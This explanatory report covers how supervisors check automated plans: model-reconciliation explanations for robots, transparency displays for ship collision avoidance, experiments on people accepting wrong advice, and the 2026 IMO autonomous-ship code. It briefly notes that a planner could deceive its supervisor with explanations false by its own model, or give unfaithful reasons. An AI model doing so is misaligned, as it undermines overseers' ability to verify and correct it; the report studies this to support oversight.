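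The share of corrections the supervisor needs depends on the task. In a standard block-stacking test domain, two or three corrections out of ten were enough for a complete explanation and three to five for a monotonic one. In a delivery domain with five differences, the supervisor needed four or all five. Computing time rises steeply with the number of differences. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Better programming can reduce this time only to a limited extent, because *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (2022) proved that the problem is among the hardest in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists think is harder than the better-known class NP. *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework* (2022) reports a method that is faster when explanations are long or plans are short.

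### Experiments with people

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of the method with students in a simulated search. In the first experiment, 22 participants took the robot's place. They saw the true map, a route, and a teammate's faulty map. They had to mark corrections on the faulty map to convince the teammate that the route worked and was the best one. Each participant explained 12 routes. Twelve participants had no other instructions, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and mostly produced minimally complete explanations.

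The researchers had expected participants to leave out irrelevant details without being told to, but participants didn't, perhaps because the maps were small and nobody was in a hurry. Most participants agreed that map corrections were necessary, but they were less sure that corrections were sufficient, and many added notes in their own words. Some compared the costs of particular routes. Others left out facts that the teammate could work out by watching, such as that a corridor must be clear because the robot had just driven through it. Leaving out such facts is reasonable when explaining a finished journey, but a supervisor who has to approve a plan in advance can't work them out by watching. The experiment is weak evidence that people naturally explain by correcting maps, since the instructions told them to mark corrections.

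In the second experiment, 27 participants acted as the supervisor. For each of 12 maps, they saw a route and had to decide whether it was the best one or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or skip to the next map. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation. The researchers also warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impassable route, although none of the routes were impassable. Participants with higher scores received larger cash bonuses.

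On half the maps, the robot followed its own best plan and offered one of three explanations at random: every difference between the maps, a minimally complete set of those differences, or a patch covering only the actions in the plan. The patch always showed that the route was passable, but on some maps it could not show that the route was the best. Participants who asked for an explanation usually reached the right conclusion, and usually recognised when a patch had not proved that the route was the best. Most said the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

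On some of the other maps, the robot followed an explicable plan, meaning the best route on the participant's own map. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, perhaps because the threatened penalty made them cautious. The opposite error matters more for supervision. When the route was not the best on their map, participants failed to ask for an explanation about 40 percent of the time, although under the theory such a route should have puzzled them. The researchers attribute this mostly to people's limited ability to work out the best route. A supervisor who notices nothing odd will not ask for an explanation, so a robot that explains itself only on request will not give one.

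*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, also reports the plan cost for each strategy. On average, the robot's own best plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Explicable plans needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, but participants found them just as odd as the robot's best plans. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) builds this trade-off into the planner by treating an explanation as another action, so the planner can compare sending the supervisor a message with, for instance, clearing a passage.

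Every correction in the second experiment was true, so the results show that people can draw the right conclusion from accurate corrections, but not that they can detect false ones. Participants' trust grew even though they had no way to check the corrections.

### What the supervisor can check

A supervisor can check a correction such as "the north corridor is blocked" by asking a firefighter inside or looking at a photograph. With the corrected map, they can also compare the routes themselves and see whether the robot's is the shortest. This makes the plan much easier to check than if the robot had only said that it chose the best route.

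Some corrections are easier to verify than others. A camera may show rubble clearly but not the depth of water in a dark corridor. The basic method counts the two corrections in the example as equally good because each is one item long. However, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value theoretically equivalent corrections differently. Chakraborti and colleagues' search lets designers weight each correction separately, so they could make the search favour facts the supervisor can check.

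A correction to the supervisor's map may be true and still not be the reason for the robot's decision. Learning that the north corridor is blocked is enough to persuade the supervisor, but the blockage did not affect the robot's choice. If the north corridor were open, the robot would still go south, because that route takes 8 minutes and the north route takes 10. The draining of the south corridor did affect the choice, because the robot would have gone east if that corridor were still flooded. A supervisor who hears only about the blockage might wrongly expect the robot to go north once someone clears the rubble.

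The definition of an explanation permits this because it depends on what makes the plan best on the supervisor's map, not on what made it best on the robot's. Engineers can check faithfulness by replaying the decision with one fact changed, as with the cargo ship. The search for a minimally monotonic explanation is similar, and here it identifies the fact that mattered. Both methods can mislead if either of two facts would have been enough to support the plan.

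### When the robot is wrong

The robot may be mistaken about the building. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) points out that the robot's model "need not be the ground truth" and that the robot can explain its plan only in terms of that model. Suppose its sensors misread the surface of the water and the south corridor is still flooded. The robot reports that the corridor has drained, so the supervisor changes a map that was correct and agrees to a bad plan.

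Honest explanations also depend on a software rule that allows only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a planner without this rule could deceive the supervisor with explanations that are false by its own model. The supervisor cannot tell from a message whether the rule was applied.

In later work, the person and the robot can correct each other. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that neither starts with complete knowledge. When the person interrupts, or does something the robot did not predict, a language model identifies which facts each side lacks. The person then confirms that they understood the robot by repeating back what it told them. The paper proposes an experiment in which a person and a robot host a dinner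 party together, but reports no results.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a version for a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. If a user asks why the arm will not open a drawer, the robot might answer that the drawer is already open according to its model. The user can reply that it is closed, and the robot updates its model. The team tested the software three times on each of 40 recorded situations. It always explained correctly why the robot could not find an object, but it correctly identified the condition preventing an action only 79 percent of the time. Many of the errors came from names in the robot's database, such as "ikea_bagganas", the product name of a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as an Ikea bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms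 raised the accuracy to 92 percent.

Besch and colleagues have not yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful. Their approach suits a wheelchair user, who can see the drawer. A supervisor outside a damaged building often has no independent view of the inside. If the robot accepts every objection, a supervisor with an outdated map could replace a correct fact with a wrong one.

### When the robot misjudges the supervisor

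The supervisor's model, M_H, is only the robot's estimate of what the supervisor assumes. If the estimate is wrong, a correction that should explain the plan may fail to do so. Suppose the supervisor has already heard about the east wall from someone else, but the robot doesn't know this. The robot reports that the north corridor is blocked, and the supervisor now thinks the robot should go east.

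A conformant explanation avoids this by working for every model the supervisor might have. In one search example, Sreedharan and colleagues leave the robot unsure about four items in the supervisor's model, which gives 16 possible models. The software can cover them all by building just two models, one in which every uncertain item makes the task easier and one in which every uncertain item makes it harder. If the robot's plan is the best one in the easy model and still possible in the hard one, it is the best in all 16. In the corridor example, the robot might not know whether the supervisor has heard about the north corridor or the east wall. After the robot reports that the south corridor has drained, all three routes are open in the easy model, and south is the fastest at 8 minutes, compared with 10 and 9 for the other two. In the hard model, only south is open. The message therefore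 works whatever the supervisor already knows about the other two routes.

Conformant explanations can include things the supervisor already knows, which may annoy them. The robot can instead ask first, for example whether the supervisor knows that a passage has collapsed, and stop there if the answer settles the matter. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) assigns probabilities to what the person may believe, but still treats the robot's knowledge as the truth. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) accounts for how an observer's beliefs about a robot change as they watch it. All of these methods need a list of possible differences, so they do not protect against misunderstandings the designers did not foresee.

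Even a supervisor with a perfect map may not find the best route, but the basic method assumes that people plan as well as the software. That is hard to believe, given that 40 percent did not ask for an explanation. A specific question, such as "why not north?", is easier to answer because the robot has to compare its plan with only one alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns such questions into constraints on the planning problem and does not try to correct the person's model. The supervisor could require a plan that goes north and see the best one available, without the robot having to guess what the supervisor believes. The comparison still uses the robot's map, so it will not reveal a mistake in that map.

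### Planners without a list of facts

Model reconciliation suits planners that store their knowledge as separate statements about places, actions and costs. Even these planners may be unable to find the best plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine discrete choices with continuously changing quantities such as speed or battery charge. This means no program can determine in every case whether a plan is the best one. The paper also questions whether an explanation needs to prove that a plan is optimal. A supervisor who mainly wants to know that a route is safe might not need that proof.

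A planner that has learned from data may contain nothing that can be compared with the supervisor's map. For example, a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no separate entry for a blocked corridor. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan and colleagues, 2019) replaces the explicit model of the user with a simple learned one that helps decide what information the user needs. With this method, nobody has to write down what the supervisor believes, but the robot still needs information about its own task that it can pass on.

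## Displays that show ship navigators what a collision avoidance system intends

A robot that corrects its supervisor's map has to estimate what the supervisor already believes. The designer of a ship's display can avoid this by keeping the system's plan and the facts behind it on the screen for the navigator to look up. The difficulty is choosing what to show, because a screen with everything on it takes a long time to read.

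In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a way to choose, the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. Transparency in this sense means showing the supervisor what the system perceives, infers, intends and expects. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, describe the model's three levels, which build on Endsley's levels of situation awareness:

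- Level 1: the system's current state, its goals and its plan of action.
- Level 2: the reasoning behind the plan, including what the surroundings allow and prevent.
- Level 3: what the system expects to happen, and how uncertain it is.

On the cargo ship from the earlier example, level 1 would show that the ship is heading north at 12 knots and is about to turn 30 degrees to starboard. Level 2 would add that a vessel is crossing from starboard, that the cargo ship has to keep clear of it, and that the water to starboard is deep enough. Level 3 would add that the ships are expected to pass about 1.5 nautical miles apart, with a range of distances in case the other vessel changes speed.

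The model specifies what a display should show but not how it should look, and Boyce and colleagues found that showing this information does not guarantee understanding. Forty-five college students watched a map of a simulated robot vehicle that accompanied a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the vehicle's current status, a second also saw its reasoning, and a third saw projections and uncertainty as well. The researchers expected each addition to improve the students' answers to questions about the vehicle, but the groups did not differ significantly in their answers or workload. On one of the trust questionnaires, trust rose during the experiment only in the group that saw status and reasoning. A study this small could have missed a modest gain in understanding, but its results are still a reason not to treat higher trust as evidence that people understand more.

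### One crossing, layer by layer

Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at the ship classification company DNV, developed a display for supervisors of automatic collision avoidance. Its layers follow the steps in which the machine processes information. The slides for van de Merwe's talk *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (2023) list what each step produces: detected objects, a risk picture, planned actions and the execution of those actions. According to the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what a supervisor needs from each step.

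The display presents these layers in reverse order. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) reason that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and only then looks into its reasoning. Their illustration shows two ships meeting head-on, but the same symbols would work for the cargo ship's crossing.

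**Planned actions.** The navigator sees a radar screen centred on their own ship. A line shows the ship's planned track for the next three six-minute steps, each covering 1.2 nautical miles at 12 knots, and the letters "GW" mean that the ship intends to give way. A side panel lists the current and next actions, including speed. If the cargo ship turns 30 degrees at once, the two vessels will be closest after about 16 minutes, so the 18-minute track covers the whole encounter. The navigator can compare the track with the chart and the traffic rules to judge whether the plan is acceptable. In the head-on illustration, the planned turn is only 12 degrees, and a navigator could question from this layer alone whether the other ship will notice it.

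The risk picture layer turns the crossing vessel red because the system predicts that it will come closer than the permitted minimum distance. Any other ship that the system has to consider during the manoeuvre turns orange. Short labels give the type of encounter and the type of vessel, and marks around the navigator's own ship show where it can manoeuvre within the next six minutes. Tables list more details about the other ships and the factors the system used to choose a safe speed. With this layer, the navigator can check what the plan is based on, for example by taking bearings of the red vessel or looking for obstacles in a direction that the display marks as open.

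The display puts a green circle around every ship the system has detected and shows an initial classification, and the tables now include the condition of the sensors. If an officer on the bridge sees a fishing boat through the window but no circle around it on the screen, the system has missed it. A supervisor on shore may have no independent view to compare with the screen.

**Action execution.** The system processes no more information at this step, so van de Merwe and colleagues add no further layer of reasons. The navigator watches to check that the ship follows the planned track.

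None of these layers shows whether the stated reasons are faithful. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the displays as concept illustrations drawn over simulated traffic, so the reasons appear to come from the designers rather than a working planner. On a real ship, the red mark could come from the calculation that caused the turn or from a separate program, like the unfaithful messages described earlier, and the navigator could not tell which.

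### What navigators understood

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, tested the approach in a controlled experiment. Thirty-four navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. In the team's earlier design work, a complex situation was one in which obstacles limited the ship's choice of manoeuvres. The experiment used four levels of transparency, which differed in how much navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The researchers measured situation awareness, mental workload and the time navigators needed to understand the system's decisions and plans.

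More transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload, but they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic raised workload, made navigators slower to understand the system, and reduced situation awareness at every level of transparency, except for comprehension, the second of Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on comprehension, and navigators understood the system's reasoning better even in difficult traffic.

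The thesis summarises these results as effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on workload. Displaying the system's reasoning slowed task performance. A slightly longer look at the screen does no harm in the cargo ship's crossing, where a collision is 20 minutes away, but in an encounter as quick as the one in the urban waterway experiment, a supervisor might still be reading when the vessels pass. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution where time is critical.

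The participants were professional navigators, which makes this better evidence about ships than most experiments on transparency. But their task was to interpret the system's information, so the results concern comprehension, not the ability to catch a mistake. Suppose the display marks an anchored vessel in red as crossing. A navigator who reports that the ship will turn to avoid a crossing vessel has understood the system but missed its error. The design work also focused on comprehension. In the final review of the displays, two navigators described how they thought the system would solve each conflict, not how they would solve it themselves. The team's traffic situations also left out bad weather and technical failures, and never put the ship in direct conflict with more than one other vessel at once.

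A more recent simulator study had more mixed results. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) built layers of labels, diagrams and simulations for an AI collision avoidance system and tested them with nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured situation awareness with a standard technique, pausing the simulation to ask participants what was going on. Participants preferred the layers that helped them foresee what would happen next, but the layers did not improve awareness equally at all three levels. The researchers also noticed a tendency toward passive decision-making. People who watch a forecast of the system's manoeuvre instead of working out their own may have nothing to compare it with.

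Navigators also valued forecasts in Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring, a decision-support system from the marine technology company Wärtsilä. It suggests a change of course or speed and can play the manoeuvre ahead on the electronic chart, assuming that other ships keep their course and speed. Nineteen Swedish participants, including officers, pilots and final-year students, tried it in a bridge simulator and then discussed it in group interviews. They liked the play-ahead function best. Some called the system a black box and wanted to know how it reached its suggestions, though they were also wary of too much information.

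Participants' opinions of the system depended on whether its early suggestions matched their own plans. They tended to dismiss the system after an early conflict, and sometimes called it dangerous, but early matches made them more tolerant of later suggestions that differed from their plans. Comparing a suggestion with one's own plan is a sensible check on that suggestion. However, a run of easy agreements is weak evidence about a later, harder case, when the navigator most needs to be critical. The interviews recorded what participants thought and did not count the bad suggestions they caught or missed. *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* also provides no such count. In that study, navigators followed routes suggested by a mock-up in a simulator and then answered questions about its trustworthiness and interpretability.

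### Catching wrong advice

Experiments outside shipping have tested more directly whether people accept good proposals and reject bad ones. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, about half of them military. In six, participants responded to proposals, such as a plan for sending drones to defend a base. Three of the six found that people judged proposals more accurately when the system disclosed more about them, and none found that accuracy fell. Workload did not rise in any of the six.

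This is the best evidence that transparency helps people catch errors, but 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. In one of the six, airline pilots checked diversion plans proposed by an automatic planner, and greater transparency led them to verify the plans less. They may have saved effort because the display already contained what they needed, or they may have stopped supervising and accepted whatever it showed. Counting checks cannot distinguish these explanations, so an experiment also has to include bad plans and record whether people accept them.

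An experiment with a simulated ship found no benefit from showing people how confident a decision aid was in its recommendations. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) reported it briefly in *When Transparency Fails*, and their *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) gives a full account along with a related experiment. Fifty-six psychology students steered a ship on a computer screen to avoid one other vessel. A decision aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student then chose. Eight of its 32 recommendations to turn were wrong. Half the students also saw a percentage that represented Caskade's confidence in each recommendation.

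Students who saw the confidence ratings followed wrong advice 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent for students who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and a further analysis found the data about twice as likely if the ratings had no effect as if they had one. The experiment therefore does not show that confidence ratings make people more likely to follow wrong advice, and there was no sign that they help people catch errors. The ratings also made no significant difference to trust or to how far apart the ships passed.

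A useful display should widen the gap between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. In the related experiment, 72 students used a version of Caskade that gave 32 recommendations, four of them wrong. Before the students started, the researchers told them that Caskade took into account the collision regulations, safety and efficiency. The students in the confidence experiment received similar instructions.

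| Students in the experiments by Pharmer and colleagues | Followed correct advice to turn | Followed wrong advice to turn | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 students, no confidence ratings | 72% | 68% | 4 points |
| 28 or so students, no confidence ratings | 74.5% | 51.3% | 23 points |
| 28 or so students, with confidence ratings | 76.2% | 60.6% | 16 points |

The 72 students followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice, but Pharmer and colleagues still regard the instructions as a success. The students followed 72 percent of Caskade's recommendations to turn, compared with 66 percent in an earlier study, which used a version of Caskade that ignored the regulations. They also followed wrong advice less often than the earlier participants, who followed it 85 percent of the time. But the researchers had changed Caskade as well as the instructions, so the comparison cannot show how much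 the instructions contributed.

The confidence experiment provides only limited evidence about ships. The researchers assigned the ratings according to each problem's difficulty, and the ratings varied much less than Caskade's reliability. Caskade displayed 65 to 69 percent confidence on the hardest problems, where it was wrong 41 percent of the time, and 75 to 80 percent on the easiest, where it was never wrong. Students therefore had little reason to treat 68 percent very differently from 76. A supervisor also can't check a percentage against the surrounding traffic, as they could a claim that a particular vessel is crossing.

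Pharmer and colleagues defined the best turn by a combined score for safety, efficiency and compliance with the rules, and advice was "wrong" if it recommended a different turn. Students who followed wrong advice passed the other ship at a greater average distance (56 to 58 pixels on the screen) than those who rejected it (about 21 pixels). The results are therefore better evidence about whether people can recognise advice that is not the best than about whether they would reject dangerous advice.

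Students became more sceptical as the problems got harder, with or without ratings. They followed about 81 percent of the advice on easy problems and 64 percent on hard ones. Pharmer and colleagues think the students learned from feedback, because a score after every trial showed how well the manoeuvre had worked. A supervisor of a reliable ship would see few errors to learn from.

### When more disclosure makes people defer

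Reasons may work better than percentages. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on giving reasons, in which participants supervised a simulated convoy of one crewed vehicle, one drone and one ground robot while looking out for targets. A software agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, some of them wrong, and participants had to accept or reject each one. The researchers varied how much of the agent's reasoning its messages contained. They treated accepting a wrong recommendation as a sign of complacency, meaning that the participant had deferred to the agent without enough scrutiny.

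In the first experiment, participants had information about events on their current route but none about the proposed alternative. Access to the agent's reasoning reduced complacency. When the messages also included information that left the situation ambiguous, complacency rose again, performance fell and trust matched the agent's reliability less well. In the second experiment, new participants had information about both routes. The agent's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, but ambiguous information again seemed to increase it, and people made decisions faster. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment.

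These results suggest that a reason helps most when it supplies a fact the supervisor lacks and can use. Participants who could already see both routes gained little from hearing why the agent preferred one. Information that a person cannot interpret may do harm, because it is easiest to assume that the machine has already taken it into account. On the cargo ship, an officer who reads "vessel crossing from starboard" knows where to look. If the display adds "track quality 0.7", an officer who does not know whether 0.7 is good enough for a 30-degree turn may let the system decide. The researchers fixed the form of the messages for each condition, so the experiments show how people use reasons but do not test whether an autonomous system's reasons are faithful.

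An explanation can also encourage deference when it describes the system in general rather than the particular case. In the experiment with 72 students, Pharmer and colleagues attribute the rise in compliance mainly to recommendations to turn left, which went against the collision regulations. Students who knew that Caskade's calculations included the regulations could assume that there was a good reason to depart from them. If the aid is wrong about the encounter, that assumption leads supervisors to dismiss their best cue that something is wrong. Pharmer and colleagues also cite an analysis of many earlier experiments, which found that transparency made people and machines more accurate together and increased people's dependence on the machine. With an aid that usually outperforms the person, greater dependence can raise average accuracy even if people catch fewer of its errors.

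Reading what the system discloses also takes attention away from the sea, and a supervisor with too little attention to spare is more likely to let the machine decide. The 34 navigators only had to interpret the display, but supervisors often have several jobs at once. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on a computer task that combined four jobs. A working control system estimated each pilot's workload and used the estimate to decide when automation should help. The display showed the automation's state and the rationale for it in only half the sessions.

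The more transparent display increased workload, a large effect that accounted for about 35 percent of the relevant variation in the measurements. Pilots also understood and anticipated the situation better with the opaque display. Their awareness was best when the display was opaque and they could choose when to hand over a job. The experiment measured workload, situation awareness and trust, but not whether pilots would catch a fault in the automation. The results show that transparency can increase workload, at least for people who are already busy.

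The review of 17 experiments describes a similar contrast in Skraaning and Jamieson's work with licensed nuclear plant operators. In two experiments, the displays showed what the automation was doing mainly next to the components it controlled. Workload fell, and operators detected more deviations in the process. In a third experiment, an automatic agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate displays showed its activities. Operators then detected fewer deviations and verified less of the system's information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not easily watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention. The type of automation also differed, so the layout may not fully explain the results.

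### Showing less at first

Van de Merwe and colleagues' ship display avoids one of these problems by drawing the plan and the risks on the radar picture, where a navigator is already looking. Designers can also hide some layers until a supervisor needs them, as long as the rules for displays and alerts don't require those layers to be shown. Vogl and colleagues recommend that displays for busy pilots be opaque by default, with explanations on demand or in particular phases of a flight. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* proposes that software estimate the operator's state and use it to decide what to explain and when.

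Explanations on demand help only if the supervisor asks for them, which participants in the simulated building search often failed to do. A navigator who sees a plausible track and the letters "GW" may never open the layer that would show that the system had missed a fishing boat. Software that chooses what to show has a similar weakness, because an undetected boat cannot trigger it to highlight the list of detected objects. One compromise is to show the green circles permanently, since an officer can compare them with the view from the bridge at a glance, and hide the tables until someone asks for them.

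An experiment could test such a compromise by giving working navigators a mixture of sound and faulty plans, including some with false reasons, while they handle the other work of a watch. The researchers would count how many faulty plans the navigators stopped in time and how many sound ones they stopped needlessly. Both counts matter, because if a display made navigators suspicious of everything, they would catch every fault but the system would be useless. A navigator who spots the unmarked fishing boat also needs a way to stop the turn and enough time to use it. Van de Merwe's slides list the lack of any means of control among the limits of transparency.

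## How the 2026 code for autonomous ships makes plans checkable

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted the first global code for ships that navigate themselves or that people operate remotely. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, resolution MSC.595(111), took effect on 1 July 2026. It is not mandatory. It uses "should" throughout, and the resolution only invites governments to put the code into effect, so a shipowner has to follow it only if the flag state, the country whose flag the ship flies, decides to apply it.

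The code covers cargo ships that fall under SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, and any remote operations centre, a place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions. It excludes warships and high-speed craft. A ship comes under the code only if its technology augments or replaces work that the crew on board would otherwise do. The provisions apply function by function, so a ship can have autonomous navigation and a conventional engine room. For each function, the code sets a goal, then functional requirements, then "expected performances" that a design can meet to satisfy a requirement.

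Suppose the cargo ship from the earlier examples sails under the code with nobody on board, and its master works in a remote operations centre. If anyone is on board, the master should be too. The master is responsible for the ship throughout the voyage, whichever functions the software performs, and only one person can hold that responsibility at a time.

### Approving the route

Under section 16.4.1, the navigation system confirms to the master that it has received the route plan correctly and can carry it out. The system should not be able to use the plan, or any later change to it, until the master has verified that it is correct and approved it. This wording describes a lock in the software, which is stronger than an instruction to check the plan because a master could forget the instruction and still set sail. If the system drew up the route itself, it has to present it in a form that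 the master can approve.

The master's approval of the voyage plan before departure is the code's strongest check on acceptability, because the master has time to compare every leg with the chart. This allows the pace that Bainbridge thought people need to follow a computer's decisions. But the code does not specify how to verify a plan, so a tired master could approve a long route after a glance. A voyage plan also cannot list the ships that the vessel will meet on the way.

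The master can also learn in advance what the ship will do if it can no longer operate within its limits, for example because of bad weather or a failed system. The ship then enters a predefined fallback state. A record that comes with the ship's certificate has a table for each fallback state, giving the conditions that trigger it and the response, so people can examine the plan before the ship needs it. Developers must assess the risks of these responses and be able to test them, and the ship must notify its operators when it enters a fallback state.

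### Keeping to a corridor

Under section 16.4.4, once the ship is under way, the navigation system should keep it within predefined limits of deviation from the route and continuously monitor its progress against the plan. The system should also alert the master if circumstances make a deviation necessary. IMO sets no figure for the limits and refers designers to its general guidelines on voyage planning.

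Suppose the limit is 0.1 nautical miles on either side of the route. A fault puts the ship 10 degrees off its heading, and there is no current. The time before it leaves the corridor is:

time = allowed deviation / (speed × sin(heading error))

At 12 knots the ship covers 0.2 miles a minute, and this error carries it about 0.035 miles sideways in that time. It crosses the limit after about 2.9 minutes. It would reach a shoal 0.3 miles to the side of the route after 8.6 minutes, which leaves the master 5.8 minutes to respond.

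A narrower corridor would give an earlier warning but more false alarms, because waves, wind and small position errors move a ship's measured position around its track even when the ship is steering well. The table assumes that this scatter follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03 miles and that the monitor takes a reading every minute.

| Limit on each side | Alarm after a 10-degree error | Time left before the shoal | False alarms |
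|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 miles | 1.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes | about 138 a day |
| 0.10 miles | 2.9 minutes | 5.8 minutes | about 1.2 a day |
| 0.15 miles | 4.3 minutes | 4.3 minutes | about one in three years |

Widening the limit from 0.05 to 0.10 miles shortens the warning by 1.4 minutes and removes about 99 percent of the false alarms. The last column treats each reading as independent. A real ship wanders slowly, so neighbouring readings would be similar and false alarms would come in clusters, but the trade-off remains. With a shoal this close, the right limit depends mostly on how long the master needs to understand the alarm and take over. Smaller errors take longer to detect but leave more time to respond. An error of 2 degrees takes 14 minutes to reach the 0.10-mile limit, and the shoal is then almost half an hour away.

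A simple heading monitor could detect the 10-degree error at once, but it would also raise false alarms when a current runs across the route. In a cross-current of about 2 knots, the ship has to point 10 degrees off its track to stay on it.

Under the code, a situation should produce no more than one alert where practicable, and designers should minimise the number of alerts, especially at high priority. Each alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do. An audible alert should lead the operator to the screen for the function that raised it, where the operator can call up at least the cause. In a centre that watches several ships, the screens should be able to sort alerts by ship and pass some of them to another workstation. These rules make alerts easier to interpret, but they do not specify how much warning time designers should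 give up to reduce the number of alerts.

### Taking over

If the master decides that the ship is off course, section 16.5 provides for an override, which IMO defines as taking over control of functions under autonomous or remote operation. The means of override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and able to give control immediately. It should be independent because the navigation software may have failed, and an override that worked only through that software would fail too.

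A master on shore also needs a working link to the ship. The code says that connectivity should withstand any single failure. If the link fails or deteriorates, the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary. From then on, the master can rely only on the response that people examined and tested beforehand.

Taking control immediately is useful only to someone who already knows what is happening. Under Section 8.7, operators should therefore have ample time and sufficient information to establish situation awareness before they assume responsibility. They could realistically have both in the cargo ship's crossing, with 20 minutes to spare, but in an encounter as quick as those in the urban waterway experiment, the master could press the button at once and still hardly know whether it was the right decision.

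The same section says that people should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026), a scholar of the law of the sea, sees a contradiction here and questions whether a function can ever be completely autonomous if a person has to oversee it and be ready to perform it. Friedman worked from a draft because the final text was not yet public. The adopted definition of "autonomous" covers equipment that determines its control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". A system can meet that definition while a person keeps the power to step in, so the two provisions are logically compatible. The practical difficulty is staying alert while watching a reliable system, as Bainbridge described. The code's only provision on this is that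 designers of watchkeeping duties should aim to keep people attentive.

### When the ship avoids another vessel

The master approved the route, but it did not include the encounter with the crossing vessel. Under section 16.4.3, on avoiding collisions and groundings, decisions to change course or speed should be timely, within safe operating limits and based on an assessment of the risk. The action should not create another situation with an intolerable risk. These criteria concern how the ship behaves, and the section does not require the system to show the master a manoeuvre in advance or wait for approval.

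Other provisions partly fill this gap. A 30-degree turn takes the ship out of a 0.1-mile corridor after one minute. If the ship holds that course until the two vessels are closest, about 16 minutes after the turn, it will be 1.6 miles from its planned track. The system therefore has to alert the master that a deviation is necessary. But IMO does not specify how long before the turn the alert has to come, or require it to describe the turn, so a system that sounded the alert as it began the turn would arguably comply.

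The code also doesn't specify where a deviation ends and a modification of the voyage plan begins. A modification needs the master's approval, while a deviation only needs an alert. A new route around a storm is presumably a modification. A 30-degree turn followed by a return to the track looks more like a deviation, since requiring approval for every such turn would fit badly with a section that says the system should act in good time. A developer could therefore call a long detour a series of avoidance manoeuvres.

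Some manoeuvres may stay within the corridor's limits. If the cargo ship slowed at once from 12 knots to 6, the crossing vessel would pass ahead of it with about 1.8 miles to spare, and the cargo ship would stay on its planned track. A monitor that measured only the distance from the track would not detect the change. The master would see that the ship was a mile behind schedule after ten minutes, but would have to work out whether the system had slowed for traffic or the engine was losing power.

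During the avoidance manoeuvre, the corridor is little help in checking conformance. It can show that the ship has left the approved route, which the master already knows, but not whether it is turning the intended 30 degrees or only 12 because the steering gear has stuck. To see that, the master needs the planned avoidance track on the screen, as in van de Merwe's display. Under Section 10.7, software should let operators verify the accuracy of its output and its performance "at any time during operations" by providing timely indicators of task status. A flag state could read this as requiring the planned track, or it could accept a light that changes from "on route" to "avoiding".

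The collision regulations call for early action, and if every manoeuvre required approval, a ship might turn too late while waiting for a distracted master to press a button. Advance disclosure avoids this delay because the system could show its intended track as soon as it has one, along with the time left before the turn, and proceed unless the master objects. The code allows this arrangement but does not require it.

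### Reasons and records

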